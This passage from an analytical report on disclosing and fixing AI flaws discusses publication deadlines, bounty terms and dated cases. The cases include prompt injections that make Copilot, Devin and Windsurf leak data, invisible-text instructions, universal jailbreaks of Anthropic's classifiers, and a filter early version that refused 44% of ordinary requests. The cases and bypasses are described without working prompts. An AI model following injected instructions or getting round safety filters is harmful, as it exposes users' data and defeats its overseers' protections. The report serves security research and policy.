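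This argument is harder to apply to jailbreaks. Publication has to make delay worse for the developer, and one more jailbreak may change very little when people have already posted dozens on social media. The developer may also have announced, as Google and OpenAI have, that it doesn't treat jailbreaks as bugs under its public bounty. Publishing one may then do little to embarrass the company, which has already conceded the problem. A universal jailbreak that produces detailed instructions for a biological weapon is different, because the company has staked its reputation on preventing that, but few responsible researchers would want to publish one while it still works.

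A developer that runs its model on its own servers may be less comfortable keeping a flaw secret than a software company was in 2003, because it can search its logs for signs that someone is using the flaw. If it finds any, it already has a reason to fix the flaw quickly, and a publication deadline adds less pressure. If it finds none, it may feel justified in waiting, though its search could have missed a reworded version of the attack.

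The premise that money buys speed is the weakest of the four for flaws in the model's learned behaviour. A company can put ten engineers on a permissions check, but adding engineers doesn't shorten a training run, and the retrained model may have to wait for the next release. The formula *k*/*t* is too optimistic here because it assumes the developer can meet any date by spending enough. If retraining takes at least 150 days, publication on day 90 leaves the flaw public and unfixed for at least 60 days, however much the developer wants to avoid that.

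A developer facing a publication deadline will look for something quicker than retraining, and it usually has a filter available. The prospect of publication may therefore get users a mitigation within days instead of months. But a deadline encourages the developer to fix whatever the finder can check on the day of publication. The easiest way to avoid embarrassment is to make sure the published prompt no longer works when a journalist tries it, and a filter that recognises the prompt and its close variants will do that.

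A publication deadline can also be less credible when it comes from an independent AI researcher than from Project Zero. Project Zero's staff have salaries, colleagues and a large company behind them, and they have published on schedule for years. An independent researcher may depend on the developer for an account, a bounty payment and a promise not to sue. Individuals do sometimes publish anyway, as Johann Rehberger did when he released flaws in AI agents throughout August 2025 for his "Month of AI Bugs". Security researchers had used the same format against web browsers in 2006, and later against other products whose makers they thought unresponsive.

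### Rushed fixes and helpful instructions for attackers

Critics of deadlines usually argue that haste produces bad repairs. Even without unusual pressure, about 7% of security fixes in open-source projects have failed to fix the vulnerability completely, and nearly 5% have harmed the software in some way. Developers rushing a filter update could most easily skip the tests described earlier, on reworded attacks and harmless requests.

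This is a good argument for some flexibility but a weak one for having no deadline. The finder can agree to a short extension if the developer shows a nearly finished fix, as Project Zero does. For a flaw that needs retraining, the two sides could set one date for a tested mitigation and a later date for the new model. That would address the 80 days of exposure in the invented example if the mitigation works well enough to make publication tolerable. A longer wait doesn't ensure a better repair if the engineers spend most of it on other work.

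A more serious objection is that attackers can learn from what is published. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a contest between software developers, their users and a hacker. Developers disclose a vulnerability by releasing an update for it, and users decide whether the update is worth installing. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker could easily find an unknown vulnerability anyway. If finding one takes a lot of work, disclosure saves the hacker that work, and he can attack everyone who hasn't installed the update.

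Ordinary jailbreaks seem to meet the condition for disclosure, since anyone with an account can search for them and many people do so for fun. A universal jailbreak that took a specialist several weeks to develop doesn't meet it. Publishing that prompt would let people who could never have developed it copy and paste it. Researchers can reduce the damage by describing the type of attack and its success rate without printing the prompt, though this makes the claim harder for others to check.

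The objection also depends on where the model runs. A developer that fixes a hosted model can switch every user to the repaired version at once, without anyone installing anything. Publication after the fix gives attackers very little beyond ideas for variants and for attacks on other companies' models. Project Zero's additional 30 days would serve little purpose for a flaw that existed only on one company's servers.

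When people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can release a corrected version but can't replace the copies they already have. Fixing a jailbreak may then achieve almost nothing, since anyone who wants the forbidden answer can keep the old copy. The prospects are better for prompt injection, because the people running the model are the potential victims and have a reason to update it or restrict what their agents may do, but they can only do this if someone tells them about the flaw. Waiting until every copy is safe would mean never publishing, so the case for publishing at a fixed date is in some ways stronger for downloaded models than for hosted ones, even though each publication also helps attackers more.

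Attackers who watch a public code repository can sometimes recognise a security fix weeks or months before the developers announce it. An AI company that repairs its open-source agent in public may therefore reveal the flaw before the disclosure date it agreed with the finder.

### Paying researchers to wait

Bounties can weaken the pressure that publication creates. In Gal-Or and colleagues' model, a bounty benefits a software developer in two main ways. Rewards make it more likely that an honest researcher finds a severe vulnerability first, and less likely that an attacker does. The developer also pays only if the researcher reports privately, which reduces its expected loss from publication it can't control. But in the argument for deadlines, that expected loss makes the developer hurry.

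Gal-Or and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy puts users at a disadvantage, because they can't take precautions against a vulnerability they haven't heard of. The effect of secrecy depends on how quickly the developer fixes flaws. If fixes are almost instant, there is hardly any secret period, and control over publication matters little. When triage has fallen behind or deployment is slow, secrecy does more to keep attackers away, but it also leaves users uninformed for longer. In this model, a developer with a bounty may even release its product earlier, because it relies on outsiders to find some of the flaws that further testing would have found. Gal-Or and colleagues caution that this result depends on the developer's ability to check reports and deploy fixes safely.

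AI companies' published terms reduce this pressure to different degrees. Anthropic's model safety bounty is the strictest, since participants may not publish a jailbreak without consent even after the company has resolved it. In the invented example, a developer that fully trusted such an agreement would again fix the moderate flaw on day 120 and the hard one on day 379. OpenAI aims to authorise publication within 90 days of receiving a report. This target is weaker than a deadline set by a researcher who has said they will publish without permission, because OpenAI still decides whether to authorise publication.

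Google automatically publishes its most highly rewarded reports 30 days after it fixes the flaw, so a slower fix means later publication. A rule of this kind can't speed up a repair the way a deadline does, but it may help indirectly if the published reports include dates and readers begin to notice which repairs took a year.

Researchers can decline the bounty and stay free to publish. Average payouts are a few hundred dollars, so some would give up little money by doing so. Giving up the programme's legal protection may be harder. A researcher who joins a programme and breaks its rules by publishing early risks losing the payout and the legal protection, and perhaps access to the model.

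Non-disclosure terms have a reasonable defence, because without the bounty the researcher might never have looked for the flaw, and a repair on day 120 is better than an unexpected attack. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, secrecy is probably worth a slower fix. The terms could still keep some pressure on the developer without releasing a harmful prompt. For instance, an agreement might let the researcher announce after 90 days that a serious flaw of a certain type remains open, much as Project Zero now names a product without explaining the vulnerability.

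### One flaw in several companies' models

A single publication deadline is hard to set when a jailbreak works on models from many developers, as some do. If one company needs 90 days to fix the flaw and another needs 170, publishing on day 90 exposes the second company's users. Waiting for the slowest company lets the others delay. One company can also reveal the flaw by announcing its own fix. Software developers have long had this problem with shared components, and bodies such as CERT/CC exist partly to coordinate a common publication date.

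Someone who finds a flaw in an AI system may not manage to tell every developer it affects. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI companies, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many AI researchers didn't know about the existing channels, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Several had asked the group where to report a flaw that affected more than one developer. Often the answer was to send it to several places, each with its own form.

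The forms for reporting flaws vary widely. OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Longer forms can speed up triage but discourage people from finishing them. Many forms omit what a developer needs to reproduce a flaw in a model. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (through a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location, which can determine which law applies. Most of the reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

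Eight of the 12 systems coordinate with other organisations, nine allow public disclosure and only three let the reporter stay anonymous. The nine include every system with some route to publication, even Anthropic's security programme, which requires written confirmation before a researcher may publish. The count therefore doesn't measure how many systems accept a deadline.

The group's answer is an open-source reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, that produces a single standard, machine-readable report. It has six required questions and shows others only when they are relevant. Reporters can download the report and send it themselves, or have the system send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. CERT, MITRE, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in developing it. The system builds on a 2025 paper by Longpre and co-authors, which argued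 for standard flaw reports and a shared way to distribute them to everyone affected.

Sending a report to five companies on the same day should at least let repairs start earlier than telling the companies one by one. But it also increases the number of people who could leak the flaw, and each company still has to decide whether it is a bug. Longpre and colleagues expect the system to speed up repairs, but their survey covers forms and rules, so it doesn't measure by how much. Their comparison lists FLARE-AI as having no route to public disclosure, so a finder who wants a deadline would have to agree on it with the recipients separately. The shared report would give them all the same starting date.

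### When finding flaws becomes cheaper than fixing them

All of this assumes that the developer has a manageable number of reports. In "Responsible Disclosure in the Age of AI" (abstract in Schneier on Security, *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, 2026), Melissa Hathaway argues that AI models now find exploitable vulnerabilities much faster than organisations repair them. She is writing about ordinary software, including old, unsupported systems, not about jailbreaks or other flaws in the models. She calls for governments, software companies, infrastructure operators and emergency teams to coordinate large-scale patching, and for sustained investment in automated repair.

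Easier discovery of vulnerabilities strengthens the case for short publication deadlines, while it can also make deadlines less effective at speeding up repairs. If an attacker with a capable model can find the same vulnerability next week, secrecy protects users for less time and a 90-day wait seems long. But a developer that receives 50 valid reports at once can't fix them all faster by reassigning engineers, because each engineer it moves was already working on another report. Giving all 50 the same deadline would then mostly affect which flaws it fixes first.

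Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier on Security, expects the flood of newly found flaws to be temporary because he thinks the models are mainly finding old mistakes of familiar kinds that companies never bothered to fix. If he is right, developers need extra help for a while and can then keep roughly the current deadlines. But if new code introduces flaws as fast as the models find them, shorter deadlines will work only for developers that can also automate much of the repair and testing.

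## How many reported AI flaws were fixed, and how fast

AI companies seldom publish the ideal evidence on repairs, which would be a list of every valid report received, with the date it arrived and the date a working fix reached users. The public evidence consists of a few totals, some dated accounts that finders or developers chose to publish, results from Anthropic's bounties on unreleased safeguards, and one dataset on open-source software.

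In the first year after Google extended its reward programme to generative AI products, it received over 140 reports about them and paid out more than $50,000. About one report in six, or roughly 23, led a product team to make a mitigation. The rest presumably included mistakes, duplicates and complaints about intended behaviour, so they weren't all unfixed flaws. The mitigation rate was similar across Google's whole reward programme, so in-scope AI flaws don't seem to have been much harder to get acted on than ordinary ones. Jailbreaks were out of scope, and including them would probably have lowered the AI rate. Google didn't say how long the mitigations took.

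*AI Security Findings Are Growing Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them* (Bozdemir, 2025) reports a much-quoted figure from the bounty platform HackerOne. By the platform's own count, valid AI-related vulnerability reports rose by 210% in a year, to 3.1 times as many, based on data ending in June 2025. Despite its title, the article does not give the number of flaws fixed or how long fixes took, and the same rise in reports could have occurred even if no flaws were fixed. For example, if a group of developers went from fixing 60 of 100 reports to fixing 120 of 310, they would be fixing twice as many flaws but a much smaller share of them.

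### Repairs within days

OpenAI made several of the quickest repairs with known dates. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two vulnerabilities that could have let a sophisticated attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

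CAISI had early access to the product and an existing agreement with OpenAI, so its experience is a poor guide to how quickly the company would act on a report from a stranger. The team first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to attackers because other protections blocked their use. After further analysis, it combined them with a hijacking of the agent itself, which worked about half the time. A researcher who reported the same two vulnerabilities before finding this combination might have had them rejected for lack of demonstrable impact.

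The security firm Zenity got a flaw fixed quickly without government backing. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* describes a vulnerability that could have let an attacker plant a remotely controlled agent inside a company that used ChatGPT. Zenity reported it on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI accepted the report within a day and had a fix in place on 8 June. The article puts the repair time at three days, which fits if the count starts at acceptance. The cause was an overly permissive setting in the software that creates agents, so OpenAI could correct it without retraining a model.

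On 4 August 2025, Aurascape, another security company, reported a way to misuse the temporary machines behind a ChatGPT feature. By its own account, OpenAI confirmed the problem that day and patched it within two weeks. Other customers' data were not at risk.

The UK AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, attacking its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI triaged more than a dozen detailed reports from the institute. Some led to product changes, others to changes in policy enforcement or further training of OpenAI's filters. The teams met roughly once a week, and after OpenAI strengthened a safeguard, the institute attacked it again.

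Towards the end of the testing, the institute could still find universal jailbreaks, but only by using sophisticated techniques and triggering many moderation flags, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned. The institute also had help that bounty hunters don't get, including prototypes, models without some of their safeguards and an exemption from bans. OpenAI's account doesn't include a repair time for any individual report. Most of the other cases lack this kind of retesting.

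VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that 16 researchers with relevant doctorates made 110 attack attempts on ChatGPT Agent. It also reports that 16 of those attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and that the company's engineers deployed fixes before launch.

### Repairs that took months, or never came

In January 2025, Aim Security told Microsoft that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its Office programs, leak a company's internal data without the user clicking on anything. The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months* reports that Microsoft released a first fix in April, new problems surfaced in May, and the full repair took about five months. Aim waited until the repair was complete to publish the flaw, which it called EchoLeak. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI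 zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) covered it on 11 June. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected.

The April release looked like a complete fix but wasn't. Counting it as the fix would put the remediation time at about three months. A 90-day disclosure deadline would also have expired around then, possibly just after the release. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, blamed the design of AI agents, which process trusted instructions and untrusted text in the same step. If he is right, it isn't surprising that the first attempt was incomplete.

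At xAI, a leaked key that worked like a password stayed usable for about two months after the first warning. The leak was an ordinary security lapse, unrelated to a model's behaviour. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported on 1 May that a member of xAI's technical staff had exposed the key in a public code repository. GitGuardian, which scans for leaked credentials, had alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key was still valid on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. xAI asked GitGuardian to submit the report to xAI's bounty programme on HackerOne. GitGuardian didn't want a reward, and objected that the extra step could delay the start of the repair by hours or days. xAI revoked the key a few hours later without replying further. This is the only dated case here in which a bounty programme visibly affected the handling of a report.

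The worst documented delays appear in Johann Rehberger's "Month of AI Bugs", published on his blog, Embrace The Red. On 6 April 2025 he told Cognition that Devin, its programming agent, could leak users' secrets in several ways. The company acknowledged the report within days but didn't answer his later questions about a fix, according to his post *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*. Willison, in *The Summer of Johann*, dates that post to 7 August, 123 days after the report.

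Rehberger had a similar experience with Windsurf, another programming agent. He reported several vulnerabilities on 30 May and received an acknowledgement but no further reply. Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* made the problem public in late August but left out the working attack because nothing had been fixed. Windsurf contacted him soon afterwards. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*, the next post in the series, said the company would work on fixes but had given no date.

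Windsurf's promise of fixes to Rehberger looks like good evidence that publication gets a developer's attention, since nearly three months of private questions had failed to do so. But the effect may have been narrow. HiddenLayer (2025), a security company, had emailed Windsurf on 1 August about a prompt injection that also leaked secrets. It wrote again on 14 August and still had no reply on 18 September, several weeks after Windsurf had promised Rehberger fixes. HiddenLayer published on 17 October.

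Windsurf did respond to some reports. According to Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025), the company said a different prompt injection was somewhat mitigated by an existing feature that asks users whether they trust a folder's authors. Rehberger mentions that Windsurf had recently lost its chief executive and core staff, which may explain its silence on other reports better than any policy on AI flaws.

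Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* concerns text that people can't see but a model can read. The programming agents Amp and Amazon Q Developer had mitigated the problem in their conventional code, but Windsurf had not. Piao and colleagues recount that Boucher and co-authors had earlier warned several commercial providers that imperceptible changes to a text's encoding could disrupt their language models. They got little response, and most of the providers made no fix at the time.

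In the cases so far, each finder chose one product. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) is a rare record of how different developers responded to the same flaw. Someone watching a user's encrypted internet traffic can often recognise the topic of a chatbot conversation, though they can't read it. McDonald and Bar Or, who both worked for Microsoft, tested 28 models and began telling the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed mitigations in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or never answered. McDonald and Bar Or published in November. They had tested three kinds of mitigation, and each reduced the leak without closing it.

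| Product and finder | Reported, and how | First response | Fix or mitigation | Published | Did it hold? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent; CAISI | July 2025, under an agreement | Not stated | Within one business day | 12 September 2025 | Not stated | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards; UK AISI | May to August 2025, under an agreement | Meetings about once a week | Various, without dates | 12 September 2025 | Stronger on retesting, but still breakable | OpenAI |
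| ChatGPT's temporary machines; Aurascape | 4 August 2025, privately | Same day | Within two weeks | After the fix | Not stated | Aurascape |
| ChatGPT Workspace Agents; Zenity | 4 June 2026, privately | Within a day | 8 June 2026 | After the fix | Not stated | SecurityWeek |
| xAI key; GitGuardian | 2 March 2025, to the employee; 30 April, to the security team | Request to use the bounty programme, after the second report | Within hours of that reply, about two months after the first alert | 1 May 2025 | Yes, the key no longer works | GitGuardian; KrebsOnSecurity |
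| Microsoft 365 Copilot; Aim Security | January 2025, privately | Not stated | April 2025; complete after about five months | 11 June 2025 | The first fix did not | The Decoder; SiliconANGLE |
| Many chatbots; McDonald and Bar Or | June 2025, to each provider | Varied; some never answered | August to October 2025 at four providers | November 2025 | Only partly | McDonald and Bar Or |
| Devin; Rehberger | 6 April 2025, privately | Within days | None known at publication | 7 August 2025 | No known fix | Embrace The Red |
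| Windsurf; Rehberger | 30 May 2025, privately | Within days | None at publication | Late August 2025 | No known fix | Embrace The Red |
| Windsurf; HiddenLayer | 1 August 2025, by email | None by 18 September | None known at publication | 17 October 2025 | No known fix | HiddenLayer |

How well a company handles its reports seems to matter at least as much as how hard the flaw is to fix. Correcting a setting is easier than redesigning how an agent reads email, which explains some of the spread. But revoking a key is simple, and xAI's still worked about two months after the first warning. Windsurf could have blocked the leaks Rehberger found with fairly simple changes to conventional code, such as asking the user before the agent contacts an unfamiliar website.

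### Anthropic's tests of unreleased safeguards

Anthropic has published far more results from its safeguard bounties than other AI companies have from theirs, but these results measure how hard the safeguards were to break, not how quickly staff repaired them. *Constitutional Classifiers* covers the first round, in which participants attacked filters meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic received 800 applications, invited 405 people, and estimates that 183 of them actively participated.

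*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task. The 90% interval is wide (3,242 to 7,417 hours), partly because the estimate relies on self-reported hours. One chart caption gives 3,000 hours. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour. It received 113 jailbreak reports, but none met its standard for a universal jailbreak, which required answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

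Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless, and others drew out very long answers that scored points because of their length. The bounty was aimed at learned behaviour, but one report that looked like a universal jailbreak was caused by a conventional bug in the surrounding software. The bug let a short stretch of text through after the filter had flagged the answer.

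The system that withstood this attack refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have released it. Staff then gave the filters many more examples of harmless requests, adjusted their thresholds and switched to a smaller underlying model. A later version designed to prevent the same harms had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. When Anthropic replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against the later version, fewer of them succeeded. But the participants couldn't adapt their attacks to that version, so the 4,720 hours are mainly evidence about the earlier system.

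Participants in later rounds did find universal jailbreaks. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for one that defeated an updated, unreleased version of the filters (Anthropic, 2025). That round ended on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to the system protecting its new model, Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how successive designs fared in human testing. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

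| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Attacks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4, at half detail or better |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1, at half detail or better |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None at close to full detail |

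In the older design, the filter checked answers without the requests that prompted them, so attackers could get the model to write answers that looked harmless out of context. Anthropic replaced it with one that checks each answer together with its request. This is probably the clearest published example of AI bounty testing that led to a redesigned safeguard, and the redesign addressed the underlying weakness instead of blocking particular prompts.

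It is unclear how much safer the new design is. Its rate of high-risk vulnerabilities was less than half the old design's, but that rate is based on only two discoveries. If the two designs had been equally easy to break, the new one would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. Participants reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks in the old design, and 100 hours to find the only one in the new design. This difference is encouraging, but the figure for the new design comes from a single case.

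The third design's clean record is also weaker than it looks, because Cunningham and colleagues judged it by a stricter definition of success, under which an attack had to draw out nearly as much detail as a model without safeguards would give. Experts working outside the bounty also found universal jailbreaks in it, using substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that finds nothing may therefore have attracted too little skill or effort. Cunningham and colleagues later built a further version, which withstood over 1,700 hours of testing by the same definition while refusing only 0.05% of real traffic.

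### Open-source AI software

Many reports with known outcomes are available for open-source AI software, the public libraries and tools that people use to build and run models. The bounty platform huntr specialises in this software. It pays the finder of a vulnerability and, unusually, also pays the project's maintainers for writing a fix if the finder hasn't supplied one.

Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, collected 6,427 reports from huntr on AI and non-AI projects. Maintainers had fixed 50.5% of the AI vulnerabilities and 99.7% of the non-AI ones. Most of the common vulnerability types in the AI projects were familiar programming mistakes, such as letting a request reach files it shouldn't, so the difficulty of retraining a model can't explain the gap.

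Some of the gap is probably because the AI reports were newer. They came mainly from disclosures between 30 September 2023 and 25 February 2025, and the non-AI reports came from the two years before that. When Ayala and Garcia collected the data, maintainers had therefore had at most about 17 months after disclosure to fix a typical AI vulnerability, and between 17 and 42 months for the others. Even with the extra time, a 99.7% fix rate is very high for projects that often depend on volunteers. It may be partly due to which of the older reports huntr made public, for example if it tended to publish them once a fix was ready.

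In the same study, AI reports took an average of 85.7 days to review, which is closer to a triage time than a remediation time. About 81.5% of reviews took between one and three months, and only 3.3% took less than a month. This narrow range may reflect the platform's timetable more than the difficulty of the reports. Ayala and Garcia infer that AI vulnerabilities take longer to resolve because their reports took longer to review than non-AI reports, but a longer review doesn't necessarily mean a longer fix.

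Ayala and Garcia found that 44.4% of the AI vulnerabilities with a CVE number were missing from the US National Vulnerability Database. They attribute this partly to the database's backlog. Many automated alerts draw on the database, so some users may never hear that a fix exists.

### Why average repair times mislead

Average repair time covers only finished repairs, so it leaves out any report the developer never fixes. Suppose a developer receives ten valid reports on the same day. It fixes four of them, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and the other six are still open on day 100. Its average repair time is 25 days, even though most of the flaws remain unfixed.

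Fixing an old flaw can also raise the average repair time. If the developer fixes one of the six neglected flaws on day 100, the average rises from 25 days to 40. A manager with a target for this average therefore has a reason to leave old flaws unfixed.

The share of all valid reports that the developer had fixed by a given day is more informative. In this example, it was 30% by day 30 and 40% by day 90. The median repair time, by which half of all reports are fixed, is not yet known but must be longer than 100 days.

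That calculation is simple because all ten reports are equally old. Now suppose that three of the six open reports were only 15 days old when someone collected the data. Counting them as failures would be unfair to the developer, but dropping them would throw away the fact that they stayed open for 15 days. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times, deals with this by looking only at the reports still under observation at the moment of each repair. There are ten on day 10, but six on day 20, five on day 30 and four on day 40. The estimated share still open after day 40 is therefore

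(9/10) × (5/6) × (4/5) × (3/4) = 0.45.

The estimated share of reports fixed within 40 days is therefore 55%, rather than 40%. The method assumes that recent reports will be fixed at the same rate as older ones, which may be wrong if the developer is falling behind. Using it on huntr's data would remove much of the problem of comparing newer AI reports with older non-AI ones, if the repair dates were available.

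The dated cases about AI products can't support a useful average repair time. The average would mix one business day for the vulnerabilities CAISI reported with five months for EchoLeak, and it would have to leave out Devin and Windsurf, which are the most important cases to include.

### Which cases become public

Publicised cases are not a random sample. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) says that the project aimed to draw attention to unresponsive developers. However, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) reports that many developers fixed vulnerabilities quickly, some within days, while others ignored reports for months. Of the 29 posts in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*, four concern Windsurf and three concern Devin, so counting posts instead of companies would give these two almost a quarter of the weight.

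If finders publicise ignored flaws more often than fixed ones, public accounts will overstate the share left unfixed. Suppose developers fix 80 of 100 reported flaws and ignore the other 20, and finders write publicly about 5% of the fixed flaws and half of the ignored ones. The public would then see four fixed flaws and ten ignored ones, so about 71% of the visible cases would be unfixed, compared with 20% of all reported flaws.

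Published cases can also overrepresent flaws that were fixed. OpenAI announced its one-day fix for the vulnerabilities CAISI found in a post celebrating their partnership, and Aurascape praised OpenAI's speed in a press release. If a finder waits for a fix before publishing, as Aim did, a flaw that is never fixed stays out of the public record. So does a flaw whose finder is bound by a bounty agreement that forbids publication. Nobody knows how large these effects are, so the mix of good and bad cases in the table can't be used to estimate what proportion of AI flaws developers fix.

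The Whisper Leak disclosure is less affected by this problem, because McDonald and Bar Or contacted many providers and reported inaction as well as repairs. But it covers only one flaw, which is unusual because users can neither see it nor prompt the model to reveal it. If more finders sent one report to many developers and published every outcome, the evidence would improve with little effort.

### How soon staff would have found the same flaws

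Even perfectly recorded repair times would not show how much sooner a flaw was fixed because an outsider reported it. That depends on when the developer would have fixed it otherwise. Suppose a developer fixes a flaw 28 days after an outsider reports it. The remediation time is 28 days whether or not the report sped up the fix. If staff would otherwise have found the flaw 60 days after the report and also taken 28 days to fix it, the report brought the fix forward by 60 days. If they would have found it after ten days, the gain is ten days, and if they were already working on it, there may be no gain.

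There is only indirect evidence of how soon staff would have found the flaws in the table themselves. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trains to find weaknesses in its browser agent so that staff can patch them. As such tools improve, outside reports are likely to save less time. But the tool's existence doesn't show that it would have found any particular flaw before an outsider did.

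Different people sometimes find the same flaw. Willison notes that two people independently reported one of the vulnerabilities in Rehberger's series, and HiddenLayer reported a similar leak to Windsurf only two months after Rehberger had. Frequent rediscovery would suggest that attackers could find these flaws too, which would make each day of delay more dangerous. It would also suggest that competent staff could have found them, which would reduce the credit due to any one reporter, although staff may not have been looking for them.

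Developers hold much better evidence on this question. When Anthropic closes an outside report as a duplicate of a flaw its staff already knew about, its records presumably include the date they learned of it. By comparing that date with the date of the outside report across enough cases, the company could estimate how often staff find a flaw first and by how long, although it would need to analyse flaws that only one side ever finds separately.

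No published study appears to have isolated the effect of a bounty on remediation time for flaws in AI systems. Ayala and Garcia compare AI projects with other projects on a platform that pays for both, so their results can't show what would have happened without payment. Cunningham and colleagues compare designs of a safeguard, and the dated cases have no comparison group.

A company could produce a credible estimate of a bounty's effect on remediation speed by adding its AI products to the programme at different times, in random order. It would then compare how long flaws of similar severity stayed open in products inside and outside the programme, including flaws that staff found and flaws not yet fixed. The comparison would still need care, because a bounty changes which flaws the company hears about. If it attracts reports of subtle flaws that nobody would otherwise have found, the average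 remediation time may rise while users become safer.

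## How the incentives of outside researchers and internal staff differ

Outside researchers and internal staff have different reasons for choosing where to look for flaws, how long to keep looking, and what to do after finding one. The first two choices affect which group finds a flaw first, and the third affects the quality of the fix.

An outside researcher who spends a week testing the chatbot page that showed people strangers' saved chats earns nothing if she finds nothing, or if somebody else reported the leak the day before. A tester on the developer's staff draws the same salary in either case, but he may know that his manager has promised to release the page on Friday. He can also read the page's code, ask the engineer who wrote it what it is supposed to do, and check every other page that uses the same code.

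| | Outside researcher | Internal staff |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | A reward for the first valid report of a flaw in scope | A salary, whatever the search turns up |
| Access | Usually only the public product | Source code, logs, unreleased versions and the people who built them |
| Legal risk | The developer may sue, or close her account | Little, because the employer assigned the work |
| Freedom to publish | Full, unless she accepts a programme's terms | Normally only with the employer's permission |
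| Career rewards | Public credit, contacts and job offers | Promotion and standing within the company |
| Responsibility for the fix | None after the report | The company must repair, test and deploy |

The entries on outsiders have much better evidence behind them than those on staff. Programmes publish their rules and rewards, and academics have surveyed participants. AI companies publish very little about how they reward employees who find flaws, so most of the staff column is inference from how employment usually works.

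### A race with one winner

Gal-Or and colleagues model the search for a severe vulnerability in ordinary software as a race between honest researchers and attackers. The developer first chooses a release date and announces its bounties, and then the researchers and attackers decide how hard to search. An attacker who finds the vulnerability first makes money from it, while an honest researcher who finds it first collects the bounty and gains some reputation. The others get nothing for their effort.

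An expert researcher who concentrates on severe vulnerabilities tries to maximise

*K* × *P* × (*p* + *r*) − *F*

where:

- *K* is the probability that a severe vulnerability remains in the released product.
- *P* is the probability that this researcher finds it first, if it exists.
- *p* is the bounty.
- *r* is the value to her of the reputation she gains, expressed in money.
- *F* is the cost of her effort.

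The full version adds a similar term for minor vulnerabilities, which bring a smaller bounty and no reputation.

If *n* honest experts and *m* attackers search equally hard for a bug that exists, each has a 1/(*n* + *m*) chance of finding it first. Suppose 20 researchers look for a bug that has a 50% chance of existing, with no attackers and no concern for reputation. A $25,000 bounty is then worth an average of 0.5 × 1/20 × $25,000 = $625 to each researcher before costs. A researcher who values her time at $50 an hour shouldn't plan to spend more than 12.5 hours on the search.

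That value is sensitive to details that a programme's headline reward leaves out:

| Change to the example | Value to each researcher |
|---|---|
| None | $625 |
| Being first also brings reputation worth $5,000 | $750 |
| Five attackers join the race | $500 |
| There is a one-in-five chance that the developer wrongly rates the bug as minor and pays nothing | $500 |
| 40 researchers take part instead of 20 | $312.50 |
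| The bug has only a 10% chance of existing | $125 |

Researchers in the model also choose how hard to search. The cost *F* equals *c*α²/2, where α is search intensity and *c* sets how expensive it is, so each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. A researcher increases her effort until any more would cost more than it brings in, which happens at α = *K*(*p* + *r*)/((*n* + *m*)*c*). Doubling the total reward therefore doubles her effort, and doubling the number of searchers halves it. Because more searchers means less effort from each, a developer that can choose whom to invite does best with fewer experts than there are attackers, or about ten experts for 20 attackers.

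The model is of limited use for studying fixes because the searchers' chances of being first always add up to one, so somebody is certain to find any vulnerability that exists. A bounty changes only who finds it. In the example without attackers, the developer would have little reason to offer more than a token sum, since one of the 20 researchers would find the bug anyway. In reality, searches often find nothing, so a bounty may increase the number of flaws found. The model also excludes the developer's staff from the search once the product is on sale, so it gives no estimate of how often outsiders would find a flaw before staff did.

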